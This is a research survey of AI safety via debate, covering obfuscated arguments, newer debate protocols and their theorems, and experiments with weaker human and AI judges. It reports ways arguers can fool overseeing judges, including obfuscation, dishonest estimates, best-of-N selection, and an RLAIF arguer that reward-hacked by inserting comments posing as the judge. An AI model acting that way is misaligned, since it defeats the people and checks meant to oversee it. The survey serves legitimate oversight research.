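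A judge would be suspicious of an argument about icebergs that relied on the digits of π. For real debates, the recipe therefore requires each subclaim to be relevant to the question and to sound like something an honest debater would say. The subclaim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should also be substantial enough that assuming it when it is false helps support the answer. After many rounds, the arguer is either defending something true or can assume many falsehoods that help support the answer.

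Counting can go wrong in a similar way. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who can count exactly only in short ranges but have a good way of estimating totals for longer ones. An arguer who overstates the total by 100 can assign 50 of the excess to each half, 25 to each quarter, and so on. The excess in each range soon becomes too small for the opponent's estimates to reveal. If the debate ends with a million short ranges and only about 100 have false counts, an opponent who guesses will reach one about once in 10,000 debates. The trick requires a very accurate estimate, because otherwise the arguer will also give wrong counts for short ranges by accident.

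Barnes and Christiano built obfuscated arguments for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They found no easier way to locate the flaws than to examine every claim, and at the early branches they could not tell which half contained the mistake. A commenter pointed out that the honest debater in the ball problem had doubted each part equally, giving the probabilities one would give knowing only that the conclusion was false.

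This evidence is suggestive but weak. The same researchers devised the arguments, played many of the debates and judged how hard the flaws were to find. When the commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that they had not tried systematically. In a 2021 interview on Filan's AI safety podcast, she said that the researchers had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works in general, and that others should not necessarily believe it. Their result shows that skilled people can write arguments whose flaws they cannot find themselves, but not how often such arguments would defeat a new opponent.

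Later writers have treated the finding as more settled than this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human experiments and that some debates will probably drift towards it. The theory supports their concern better than the experiments do, since the example with prime factors needs no experiment. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still describes obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle for earlier debate protocols, though newer rules avoid the problem for some kinds of question.

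### What the judge sees

A correct argument and an obfuscated one might each have 1,024 steps. In a debate over either one, the arguer says that every step is almost certainly right, and the opponent says that there is a mistake somewhere but cannot say where. The opponent is bluffing about the correct argument and telling the truth about the obfuscated one.

If the judge examines 50 random steps, all of them will be sound in the correct argument, and all will be sound about 95% of the time in the obfuscated one. Having the two sides state their confidence, under rules that reward accurate estimates, helps very little, because the honest estimate for each step of the obfuscated argument is 99.9% and the dishonest one is 100%. A judge who finds the physics confusing cannot tell which estimate is better.

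The judge then needs a rule for when nobody can locate a flaw. Accepting such arguments gives a high miss rate, because an arguer who follows the recipe will win. Rejecting them gives a high false-alarm rate, because an opponent can defeat any long, correct argument by claiming it has a mistake somewhere. Debate was supposed to avoid this choice by making the opponent point to the mistake.

### Three replies

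Nobody comes to believe something by the route an obfuscated argument takes, but this may not make such arguments easy to spot, because an honest debater's argument may not follow the debater's own reasoning either. An expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson has no reason to trust. In a debate, the expert has to justify those intuitions or replace them with a longer argument that doesn't rely on them, and the result may look as contrived as a dishonest argument.

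Experts can sometimes sense when an argument is obfuscated. Barnes told Filan that a mechanics argument might look fishy to her because energy arguments are generally simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea which kinds of argument were reasonable. A commenter suggested that the honest side could open a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she doubted it would work if the only evidence was a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that one approach was messy and another clean. The judge cannot check that feeling without having solved those problems.

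The judge also can't solve the problem by distrusting every long argument that fails if any step fails, because correct arguments can have the same form. Barnes and Christiano began to write out correct arguments for two of their physics problems, and each argument had about 30 claims before it was half written. For the claims at the ends of the branches, the probabilities given by the two sides never differed by more than about 100% against 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

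The most natural reply is that a capable opponent would have found any real flaw. The judge can assess this reply if they know how hard the flaw would be to find. It is convincing for a short proof about a primality test, but not for a claim that RSA-2048 has no factors, because we would expect years of searching to fail even if factors existed. Most arguments lie between these two cases, and the arguer has to persuade the judge that this opponent would have found a flaw in this argument. That may be false, or the arguer may not know whether it is true. The arguer may also know it only from having seen many similar cases, and so be unable to show the judge why. Such reasoning has misled mathematicians, as when the absence of a known flaw seemed to support Kempe's incorrect proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years.

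### What a limited opponent can establish

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if both debaters can do only computations that run quickly, a judge can trust only answers to problems in the complexity class MA.

MA stands for Merlin, the arguer, and Arthur, a checker who may toss coins. Merlin sends Arthur one certificate, which Arthur must check quickly. If the claim is true, some certificate will very probably convince Arthur. If it is false, any certificate will very probably fail. MA is therefore NP with a checker who may use random tests and make rare mistakes. For example, Merlin might claim that certain numbers, put into two enormous algebraic formulas, make them equal for every value of *y*. Merlin sends the numbers, and Arthur tries a few random values of *y*. As in the sum-check protocol, these random tests will almost certainly expose a false claim.

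Most computer scientists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE or NEXP. Debate falls back to MA because the judge can no longer count on the opponent to find a flaw. The argument then has to be short enough to write down and check in full, or robust enough for the judge to check by sampling. A commenter on *Debate update* proposed that both sides write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand, so that the opponent can quote the unsupported passages. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she expects people to run debates in practice, but that it does not go beyond MA.

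*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how obfuscated arguments create more work for the debaters. Suppose an AI system can reach an answer in 1,000 steps, but a person would need 1,000 smaller steps to follow each one, so an argument the person could follow in full has a million steps. Debate is meant to spare the debaters from writing them all. The arguer writes out the 1,000 large steps, the opponent names one, and the arguer expands only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if the opponent knows that one of the large steps is wrong and doesn't know which, the arguer has to expand them all. The debaters then do all the work that debate was meant to save them, though the judge may still read very little, because the opponent can search the million steps and point to a wrong one.

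The million steps might also be impossible to produce. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write down an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may rest on concepts the layperson lacks, or on long experience. An AI system may likewise rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, as Barnes explained to Filan, the system could defend the rule in a debate by stating how well it worked on each half of the training data, and its opponent could attack whichever figure was false. In practice, neither side will remember the results in enough detail to know which figure is false.

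## Debate rules designed to stop obfuscation

An obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can locate, works because the arguer never has to finish it. For example, the arguer can assert that a 617-digit number has no factor in some range without proving it, and the opponent then has to find the factor. Since 2023, computer scientists have proposed three sets of debate rules that remove this advantage. Each requires more of the arguer, so some correct arguments can no longer win.

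### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the arguer to write out the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The opponent then picks one step, and the judge checks only that one. Earlier theorems about debate needed all-powerful debaters, but here the honest side needs little more time than it would take to work out the answer, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

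The rule stops obfuscation because the arguer can no longer rest the case on a claim that nobody can check. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime because no smaller number divides it, the arguer would have to write out a division for every candidate up to its square root, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ divisions. If the arguer does write out every step, the opponent can check them all in roughly the time they took to write.

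Steps that depend on human judgement are harder to handle, because people disagree. The researchers' example is an AI system that reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It is told to collect the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine what is left. Suppose the arguer discards a study and states that 75% of people would call it clearly flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the arguer wins if close to 75% of them agree. If the opponent does not object, a random draw excludes the study with 75% probability. Each side supplies half of the randomness without seeing the other half, so neither can rig the draw.

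A dishonest arguer could still misstate a thousand such probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point each. No poll of raters would notice any one of these errors, but together they might change the answer. The theorem therefore assumes that if every probability moves by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer moves by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements the judge needs then grows with *K*² and does not depend on the length of the argument. With *K* equal to 1, the rules as written require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though a tighter proof would presumably reduce that number.

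These rules burden the arguer more than the judge. In the last section's example, recursive debate let the arguer write 2,000 steps instead of a million, but under these rules it has to write all one million. For a large program, it would have to document every piece of the code so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism.

If no complete argument of a practical length exists, the arguer can't win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only arguments that a person could judge by reading them in full. The theorems also assume that debaters can predict very accurately how people would judge any step, and the researchers leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

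### Making the arguer find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to recursive debate in 2025 and changed who has to point to a mistake. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains the new rules in plain terms. The arguer, called the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, now only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover must then choose a subclaim whose estimated probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judge rules on the last one.

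Suppose the arguer defends a false claim with ten subclaims. The claim needs all ten, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. A round might go like this:

1. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0%, and the arguer says that this is too low.
2. The arguer states the ten subclaims.
3. The estimator says that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim therefore has a probability of 90%.
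4. The judge compares these probabilities with the earlier 0%. They agree, because the claim needs all ten subclaims, so the arguer earns nothing for having objected.
5. The arguer picks the fourth subclaim and says that 90% is too low.
6. The judge rules on the fourth subclaim. If it is true, the arguer gains 0.1 points, the distance from 90% to 100%. If it is false, the arguer loses 0.9.

The fourth subclaim is true nine times in ten, so if the arguer says the estimator's 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times for every time it loses 0.9, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero. To gain on average, the arguer would have to know something about the subclaim that the 90% doesn't reflect.

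This moves the burden of proof. Under the earlier rules, an opponent who was sure of a flaw but could not locate it lost the debate. Now the estimator can express that certainty without locating the flaw, and it wins if neither side can say where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the author can say where. The reviewer can now give the code low marks without naming a bug, and the author has to supply enough tests to show that the marks are too low.

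The scoring is meant to keep the estimator from winning by doubting everything, which would be as bad as the arguer winning by obfuscation. The stakes rise each round, so an estimator who lies early should lose more later than it gained by lying.

For example, suppose the arguer claims that most of twelve studies support the use of a drug, and that eight of them really do. The stakes are 1/16 of a point at the start, 1/4 in the next round and a whole point when the judge rules. At the start, a random draw uses the estimator's probability to decide whether the claim counts as true, and the arguer earns the 1/16 if it does. An honest estimator would give 100%. A dishonest one gives 20%, which reduces the arguer's average earnings at this stage from 0.0625 to 0.0125. The arguer says that 20% is too low, and the estimator now has two options:

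- It can give honest probabilities for the twelve studies. These imply that the claim is certain, which contradicts the 20%. The arguer earns 0.8 times the stake of 1/4, which is 0.2.
- It can keep lying. Its probabilities must then make the claim fail 80% of the time, and the claim fails only if at least two of the eight supporting studies do. Those eight must therefore fall short of 100% by an average of at least 20 percentage points. The arguer picks one that the estimator rated at 80% or lower and says that this is too low. The judge confirms that the study supports the drug, and the arguer earns at least 0.2.

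Either way, the lie saves the estimator 0.05 and costs it at least 0.2.

### What the theorem guarantees

The formal result establishes completeness and soundness, the two properties an interactive proof needs. Completeness means that an honest arguer can secure a fixed minimum reward (1/16 in the example) against any estimator, provided that its argument is stable (a condition explained below) and that it knows the answer to every subclaim. Soundness means that, for any strategy the arguer adopts, some estimator using not too much more computing power can hold the arguer's average reward to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. An arguer who always lies therefore earns almost nothing. Soundness does not depend on stability, so a dishonest arguer gains nothing by choosing an unstable argument.

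An estimator can defend itself even when it cannot solve the subclaims, because it only needs probabilities that this particular arguer can't tell from the truth. The proof constructs these probabilities by starting from even odds, looking for any pattern the arguer could exploit, adjusting the probabilities to remove it, and repeating. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this takes a limited number of adjustments.

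But nobody could run this procedure, as the paper points out, because each adjustment uses the true answers, which are not available. The procedure proves that a good estimator of modest size exists, but not that training would find it. For training, the paper suggests updating the estimator several times for each update to the arguer. The estimator's size is also modest only if each round has few subclaims, because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false. Twelve subclaims have 4,096 combinations, while fifty have more than 10¹⁵.

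The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. In the example with ten subclaims, an arguer who says "too high" will be right by luck one time in ten and score 0.9 points. The scores give AI systems an incentive to learn honesty over thousands of debates, but a judge who watches only one may still see the wrong side win.

The estimator also has to know what the arguer knows. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens when only the arguer knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both sides have the same rules of thumb, as two copies of one model would, and that the protection fails if the arguer is stronger or very different. The judges' errors matter too. Another commenter imagined judges who always find gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable, a bias that an arguer could exploit through its wording. Irving called this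 a big issue because it could produce a wrong answer even if the judges ruled on every subclaim.

### Correct arguments that lose

An argument is stable if its conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. The corrected version of the theorem measures stability with a number, ρ (rho). If the probability of every subclaim is off by at most some small amount, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρ times that amount. In the example of the twelve studies, ρ is 4 because a quarter of the eight supporting studies have to fail before the conclusion does.

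Now suppose that there are 99 studies and that 50 of them support the drug. The claim that most studies support it is still true, but it would be false if any one of the 50 did not, and ρ is 50. An estimator can give the claim 20% and defend that estimate by rating each of the 50 studies at 98.4%. The arguer earns only 0.016 points for proving that 98.4% is too low. The estimator saved 0.05 points by lying at the start, so with the same stakes as before, it still gains overall.

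An argument in which every step must hold is even more delicate, because its ρ is the number of steps. The last section described a correct argument and an obfuscated one, each with 1,024 steps. For both, the estimator can say that exactly one step is false, so each is 99.9% likely to be true. The arguer then earns about 0.001 points on average for the correct argument and nothing for the obfuscated one. Both scores are far below the 0.0625 that an honest arguer should get, and telling the two arguments apart by score would take very many debates. Raising the permitted ρ to 1,024 would not help much, because the minimum reward for honesty would then be about one millionth of a point.

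These rules therefore have a high false-alarm rate on long arguments that fail if any step fails, which include most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that where people's judgement is uncertain, a conclusion that depends on tiny changes in one probability is not reliable anyway. Researchers who combine medical studies already test for this by dropping one study at a time to see whether the result changes. The reply seems right for a body of evidence but is less convincing for a legal contract, because a bad clause is harmful however the evidence is arranged.

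A debater can make some unstable arguments stable by replacing each uncertain judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. John von Neumann used the same idea in 1956 to design reliable machines from unreliable parts. This method works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Five studies that rely on the same faulty patient records provide only one piece of evidence, and the debate cannot reveal this because its rules do not test for independence. An argument left unstable is a problem only for honest debaters, but one made stable in this way can mislead the judge if its evidence is not independent.

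Independent evidence may also be hard to imagine. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on other problems with debate, suggested testing debate with the question of whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the book but the judge can't, and a dishonest debater may describe a different but valid proof. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau thought it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

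### A flaw in the theorem itself

The first preprint on these rules appeared in June 2025. Its main theorem depended on a definition of stability that contained an error, which the researchers corrected in a version dated 23 July 2026.

Comparing the two definitions suggests that the original went wrong by requiring the conclusion to be less uncertain than the subclaims. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with perhaps 95%. That is reasonable if the doubts about the subclaims are separate. But suppose an estimator assigns a 10% chance to all twelve studies being wrong together. Each study and the conclusion then have the same 90% probability, so the requirement fails.

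The original definition counted this as a large error because it used the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Once the first study has failed, this estimator gives the second a probability of 0%. The arguer can rarely benefit from this error, however, because it arises only in the 10% of cases where the first study fails. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim and allows errors to grow by a factor of up to ρ.

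Only completeness uses stability, so the mistake affected whether honest arguers would win, not whether liars would lose. It went unnoticed even though critics were discussing the condition it concerned, because it was in a definition, where readers tend to look for a term's meaning and not for mistakes. The paper's acknowledgements thank Barnes for "good probing on the stability requirement" and six other people for detailed comments. They also thank Lean for refusing to accept Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. Lean can check only what someone has formalized, and a complete formal proof would have had to deal with correlated doubts as well.

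### Choosing a subclaim at random

In October 2026 Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Brown-Cohen published simpler rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The arguer again breaks the claim into subclaims, but now also states which of them are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above a limit fixed in advance, the arguer loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one until the judge can rule.

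Suppose the arguer claims that most of twelve studies support the drug, and says that eight of them do. If the main claim is false, at most six studies support the drug, so at least two of the eight subclaims must be false. An opponent who picks one of the eight at random has at least a one in four chance of choosing a false subclaim. For more complicated arguments, a standard calculation called a linear program gives both ρ and the probability with which to pick each subclaim. The chance of picking a false one is always at least 1/ρ.

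If the subclaims have subclaims, the chances of catching a lie at each level multiply. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, the opponent has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, so 300 debates would catch it about 99% of the time. Checking everything instead would mean judging about 970,000 subclaims if each claim had 99. Deeper arguments require many more debates, because with ten levels a single debate might have only a one in a million chance of catching a lie.

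The new rules accept the same kinds of argument as the prover-estimator rules, but give better guarantees. The limit on the miss rate holds for every individual question, not just on average. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier than when the estimator has to adapt to a particular arguer.

The opponent also doesn't need to know which subclaim is false or how likely any of them is. It only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, do the calculation and pick one at random. The opponent can therefore be much less capable than the arguer, and the one in four chance stays the same however clever the arguer is. This is in effect a return to sampling, and the researchers note that the robust computations of Chen, Kalai and Xi satisfy a special case of their condition.

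The judge still has to rule correctly on the final subclaim and confirm that the subclaims, if true, would settle the claim. For instance, the judge may have to confirm that agreement among most published studies is a good enough reason to believe the drug works. An arguer loses if their breakdown of the claim is hard to confirm, even when it is correct.

The same paper proves that no other rules of this general kind could do much better. Suppose an argument has 1,024 different steps, all of which must hold, and a checker wants to be right 90% of the time, whether the argument is correct or flawed. The theorem implies that the checker needs at least 820 judgements, even if it can see the whole argument and has an honest opponent's help. That count includes judgements the opponent makes itself by predicting what a person would say. The limit also applies to doubly efficient debate, because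 although the person judges only one step, the opponent has to examine them all.

The proof treats human judgement as a black box. An opponent who understood the subject might do better by recognising that such proofs usually fail at a certain kind of lemma. The researchers suggest that rules might use the opponent's problem-solving ability, but they do not know how. Reading the "code" of human judgement, as IP = PSPACE would require, seems implausible to them.

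### Whether obfuscation is still a problem

Barnes, who helped discover the problem, was impressed by the technical work on the prover-estimator rules when they appeared. But she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. She also found the title *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* a little misleading.

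Pfau asked why, since many people had thought that obfuscation let liars win, and the theorem shows that liars need not win. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. Anyone can stop obfuscated arguments from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In 2020 she and Christiano had asked for a way to tell obfuscated arguments from correct ones that look similar, and she did not think the new rules solved the examples in their original post.

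Her objection seems correct to me, and the later rules do not resolve it. The October rules reject the correct 1,024-step argument as firmly as the obfuscated one, and their lower bound shows why rules of this kind can't separate the two efficiently. The theorems are still useful because a judge no longer has to choose between believing a liar and relying on an opponent's luck, and the arguments that lose unfairly belong to a known class.

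Barnes saw two ways in which debate might still work. The first is that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most false claims or because most things the debaters know have a short, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second is a set of rules that identifies arguments the debaters understand well enough to find any flaw quickly. Mathematicians understand the proof that a primality test works in this way, but nobody has that understanding of an argument that a number is prime because each range in a list supposedly contains no factor.

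Irving agreed. He and Brown-Cohen had already conceded in their post that the theorem leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. Irving wanted more experiments with human participants and collections of questions designed to provoke obfuscation, because he thought the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

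## How weaker judges have done in experiments

The theorems about debate assume that the judge rules correctly on the small question left at the end. Experimenters have mostly tested something simpler, whether a weaker judge reaches the right answer more often after hearing a debate. They usually record which answer the judge accepted, but rarely whether the judge could say what was wrong with the other side's argument. In these experiments, a miss means the judge accepted a wrong answer, and a false alarm means the judge rejected a right one.

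The usual comparison is with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody argues against it.

The early experiments used questions about long texts. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer them. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same in 2024 with AI debaters. That year Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge, and judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered unaided. This suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting a text the judge had not read. A judge can confirm a quotation without any skill in the subject, so those experiments are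 weak evidence about a judge who can see the whole argument but not what is wrong with it.

### People judging Claude Opus 4.5

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well. One pair is about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement is that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it focused on exploratory research.

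Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited English-speaking judges through an online recruitment site. Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate. About half started with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

One study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. Before a debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Other judges questioned a single copy of Claude, which defended whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and they became more confident.

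The 16-point rise was statistically significant by the researchers' test, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. With two statements to choose from, judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have risen from 41.3% to 50% on average. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom were right after the debate, which is compatible with a true accuracy between about 47% and 67%. The nine-point difference between the final scores of the debate group and the adviser group could also be due to chance in groups of this size.

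Another condition gives debate some more support. Judges who were going to discuss the case in small groups first read a debate on their own, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%. The discussion that followed did not raise it further. Voting worked better than discussion. When the researchers combined individual judges' answers into group votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

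Confident judges were right more often. Among all those who judged a debate alone or before a discussion, 61% were right. Among the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. Someone using debate to check an arguer could therefore act only on the confident verdicts, but this would leave most cases undecided.

### AI judges who already knew the answer

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgments from eight AI models. When the models judged without special instructions, only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate with debate, rising from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debates and from 84% to 77% after hearing an adviser. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, fell from 72% to 48%, about the same as guessing.

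The researchers think debate helps most when it gives the judge facts the judge lacks. Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models started with high scores and had little to gain. If this is right, the people improved for much the same reason as the earlier judges who could not see the text, and the experiment is better evidence about judges who lack facts than about judges who reason weakly. The researchers also acknowledge that the questions were simple and that no expert had verified the statements.

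In a further test, AI judges were told to start from a true or a false general belief, and then discussed the debate in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two gave up a right answer 26% of the time but a wrong answer only 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, where such judges gave up a right answer 19% of the time and a wrong answer 26% of the time. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. Discussion could even make judgments worse when the judges shared a blind spot.

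### How often the adviser is wrong

A single adviser can be more useful than a debate if the adviser is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B as judges of claims about Covid-19 and the climate. An adviser who argued for the truth raised the judges' accuracy, and one who argued for a falsehood lowered it sharply. Overall, an adviser could help or harm the judges more than debate, which gave steadier results, especially for the weaker judge.

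Suppose a judge is 90% accurate with an adviser who is right, 30% accurate with one who is wrong, and 70% accurate after a debate. The adviser is the better choice only if they are right more than two thirds of the time. Experimenters who assign the adviser's position at random make it wrong half the time, so their design favours debate. An adviser who chose their own answer might be right far more often. The main argument for debate is that a checker who needs help usually doesn't know how often the adviser is right.

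### Code and puzzles with nothing hidden

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this bias by letting the arguer work out its own answer and defend it. In the debate condition, a second copy of the same model, the critic, examined the answer and could agree with it. A weaker model, the judge, could see the full problem and answer, and then decided whether the answer was correct.

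The problems were 976 programming contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even when most of the answers are right.

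| Task | Arguer and critic | Judge | Arguer solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 16 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 7 to 14, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | none |
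| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | none |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it judged a stronger model's solutions much better with a critic's help. In the three pairings that improved, the critic lowered the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false-alarm rate roughly unchanged. We would expect this result if critics supply certificates, meaning evidence the judge can check without being able to solve the problem. For example, a critic could name an input on which a program fails, or a part of the grid that contradicts the proposed rule.

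Pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases when it heard only the arguer, but in 16% to 31% when a critic also took part. Instead, it summarised the disagreement and weighed one side's word against the other's.

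Both conditions failed together in both unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. A separate post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge and also reports gains in mathematics. The judges' own scores don't show where that level lies, because Gemini 3 Flash solved far fewer problems than Qwen3-4B but was given much harder ones.

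The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit. When the two sides went on to argue, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second adviser did not close the gap either. The judges seem to have needed independent criticism more than further argument.

### Five copies of one model

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to renew worn-out mathematics tests, includes a smaller experiment on checking answers. The experiment used 58 hard competition problems and 195 proposed answers, 58 right and 137 wrong. In one setup, a single copy of GPT-5.2 judged each answer. In the other, five copies discussed it for up to five rounds, each with its own job, such as checking the algebra, testing extreme cases or solving the problem independently. In every round, each copy had to respond to an opposing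 claim and make a new check. The group accepted an answer only if at least three copies judged that the evidence supported it.

On average over three runs, the single judge accepted 24.7 wrong answers and the group accepted 3.0, so the miss rate fell from 18% to about 2%. The share of right answers rejected also fell, from 48% to 36%, although a stricter rule for acceptance would normally raise it. The group rejected some right answers because the solutions were too hard for it to confirm, and others because a copy raised a mistaken mathematical objection.

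The group used up to 25 model calls for each answer, while the single judge used one. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra calls as well as to the discussion. Their experiment doesn't compare the group with a vote over 25 independent judgments, which would be a fairer test. That comparison may matter, because Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, mention a 2024 result that models debating one another reasoned no better than a majority vote over the same number of answers.

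The experiment also used five copies of the same model, so it had no stronger arguer or weaker judge. It shows that a reasoner can get much better at checking answers at its own level by working harder, but it did not test whether the same effort would help with a stronger arguer's work.

### Arguers who learn what the judge will accept

The arguers in the experiments so far relied on skills they already had. A developer who used the judge's verdicts to train an AI system would reward it for winning, and it could learn to win with wrong answers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on human approval can produce convincing but false answers.

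Selection alone can cause the problem, without any training. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of an arguer's wrong answers, and its errors are independent. If the arguer writes 20 different wrong answers to one question and submits the one the judge likes best, the judge has an 88% chance of accepting it.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, tested best-of-N optimisation with up to 20 attempts on ten programming questions. As the number of attempts rose, the arguer won more often but was right less often. This effect disappeared when the researchers added a critic. Optimising the critic as well brought further small gains, but these were not statistically significant, and ten questions is a very small sample.

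Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and trained the arguer. They used *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (the "RLAIF" of the title), in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The arguer was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The problems were competition mathematics with known answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the arguer's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the arguer model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

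The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The arguer started out slightly worse but soon overtook it.

When the arguer trained alone, its accuracy improved at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or an opponent, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated the arguer's steps instead of testing them.

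With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer during training. The arguer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The researchers concede that their statistics overstate the certainty of the two-point gain, because they treated repeated attempts at the same question as independent. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, since a developer without an answer key could not tell when the arguer had begun to fool the judge, and so would not know when to stop training.

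### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. It could now rarely solve the problems itself and had to rely on what it read. Its verdicts worsened fastest when the arguer was alone, more slowly when there was a critic, and slowest when the arguer could also reply to the critic.

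The reply restored part of what the judge had lost. With it, the handicapped judge got worse at about the same rate as the ordinary judge with only a critic, but it was less accurate from the start. The arguer was nearly as accurate as it had been under the ordinary judge. A reply made no difference to the ordinary judge, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found without training any models.

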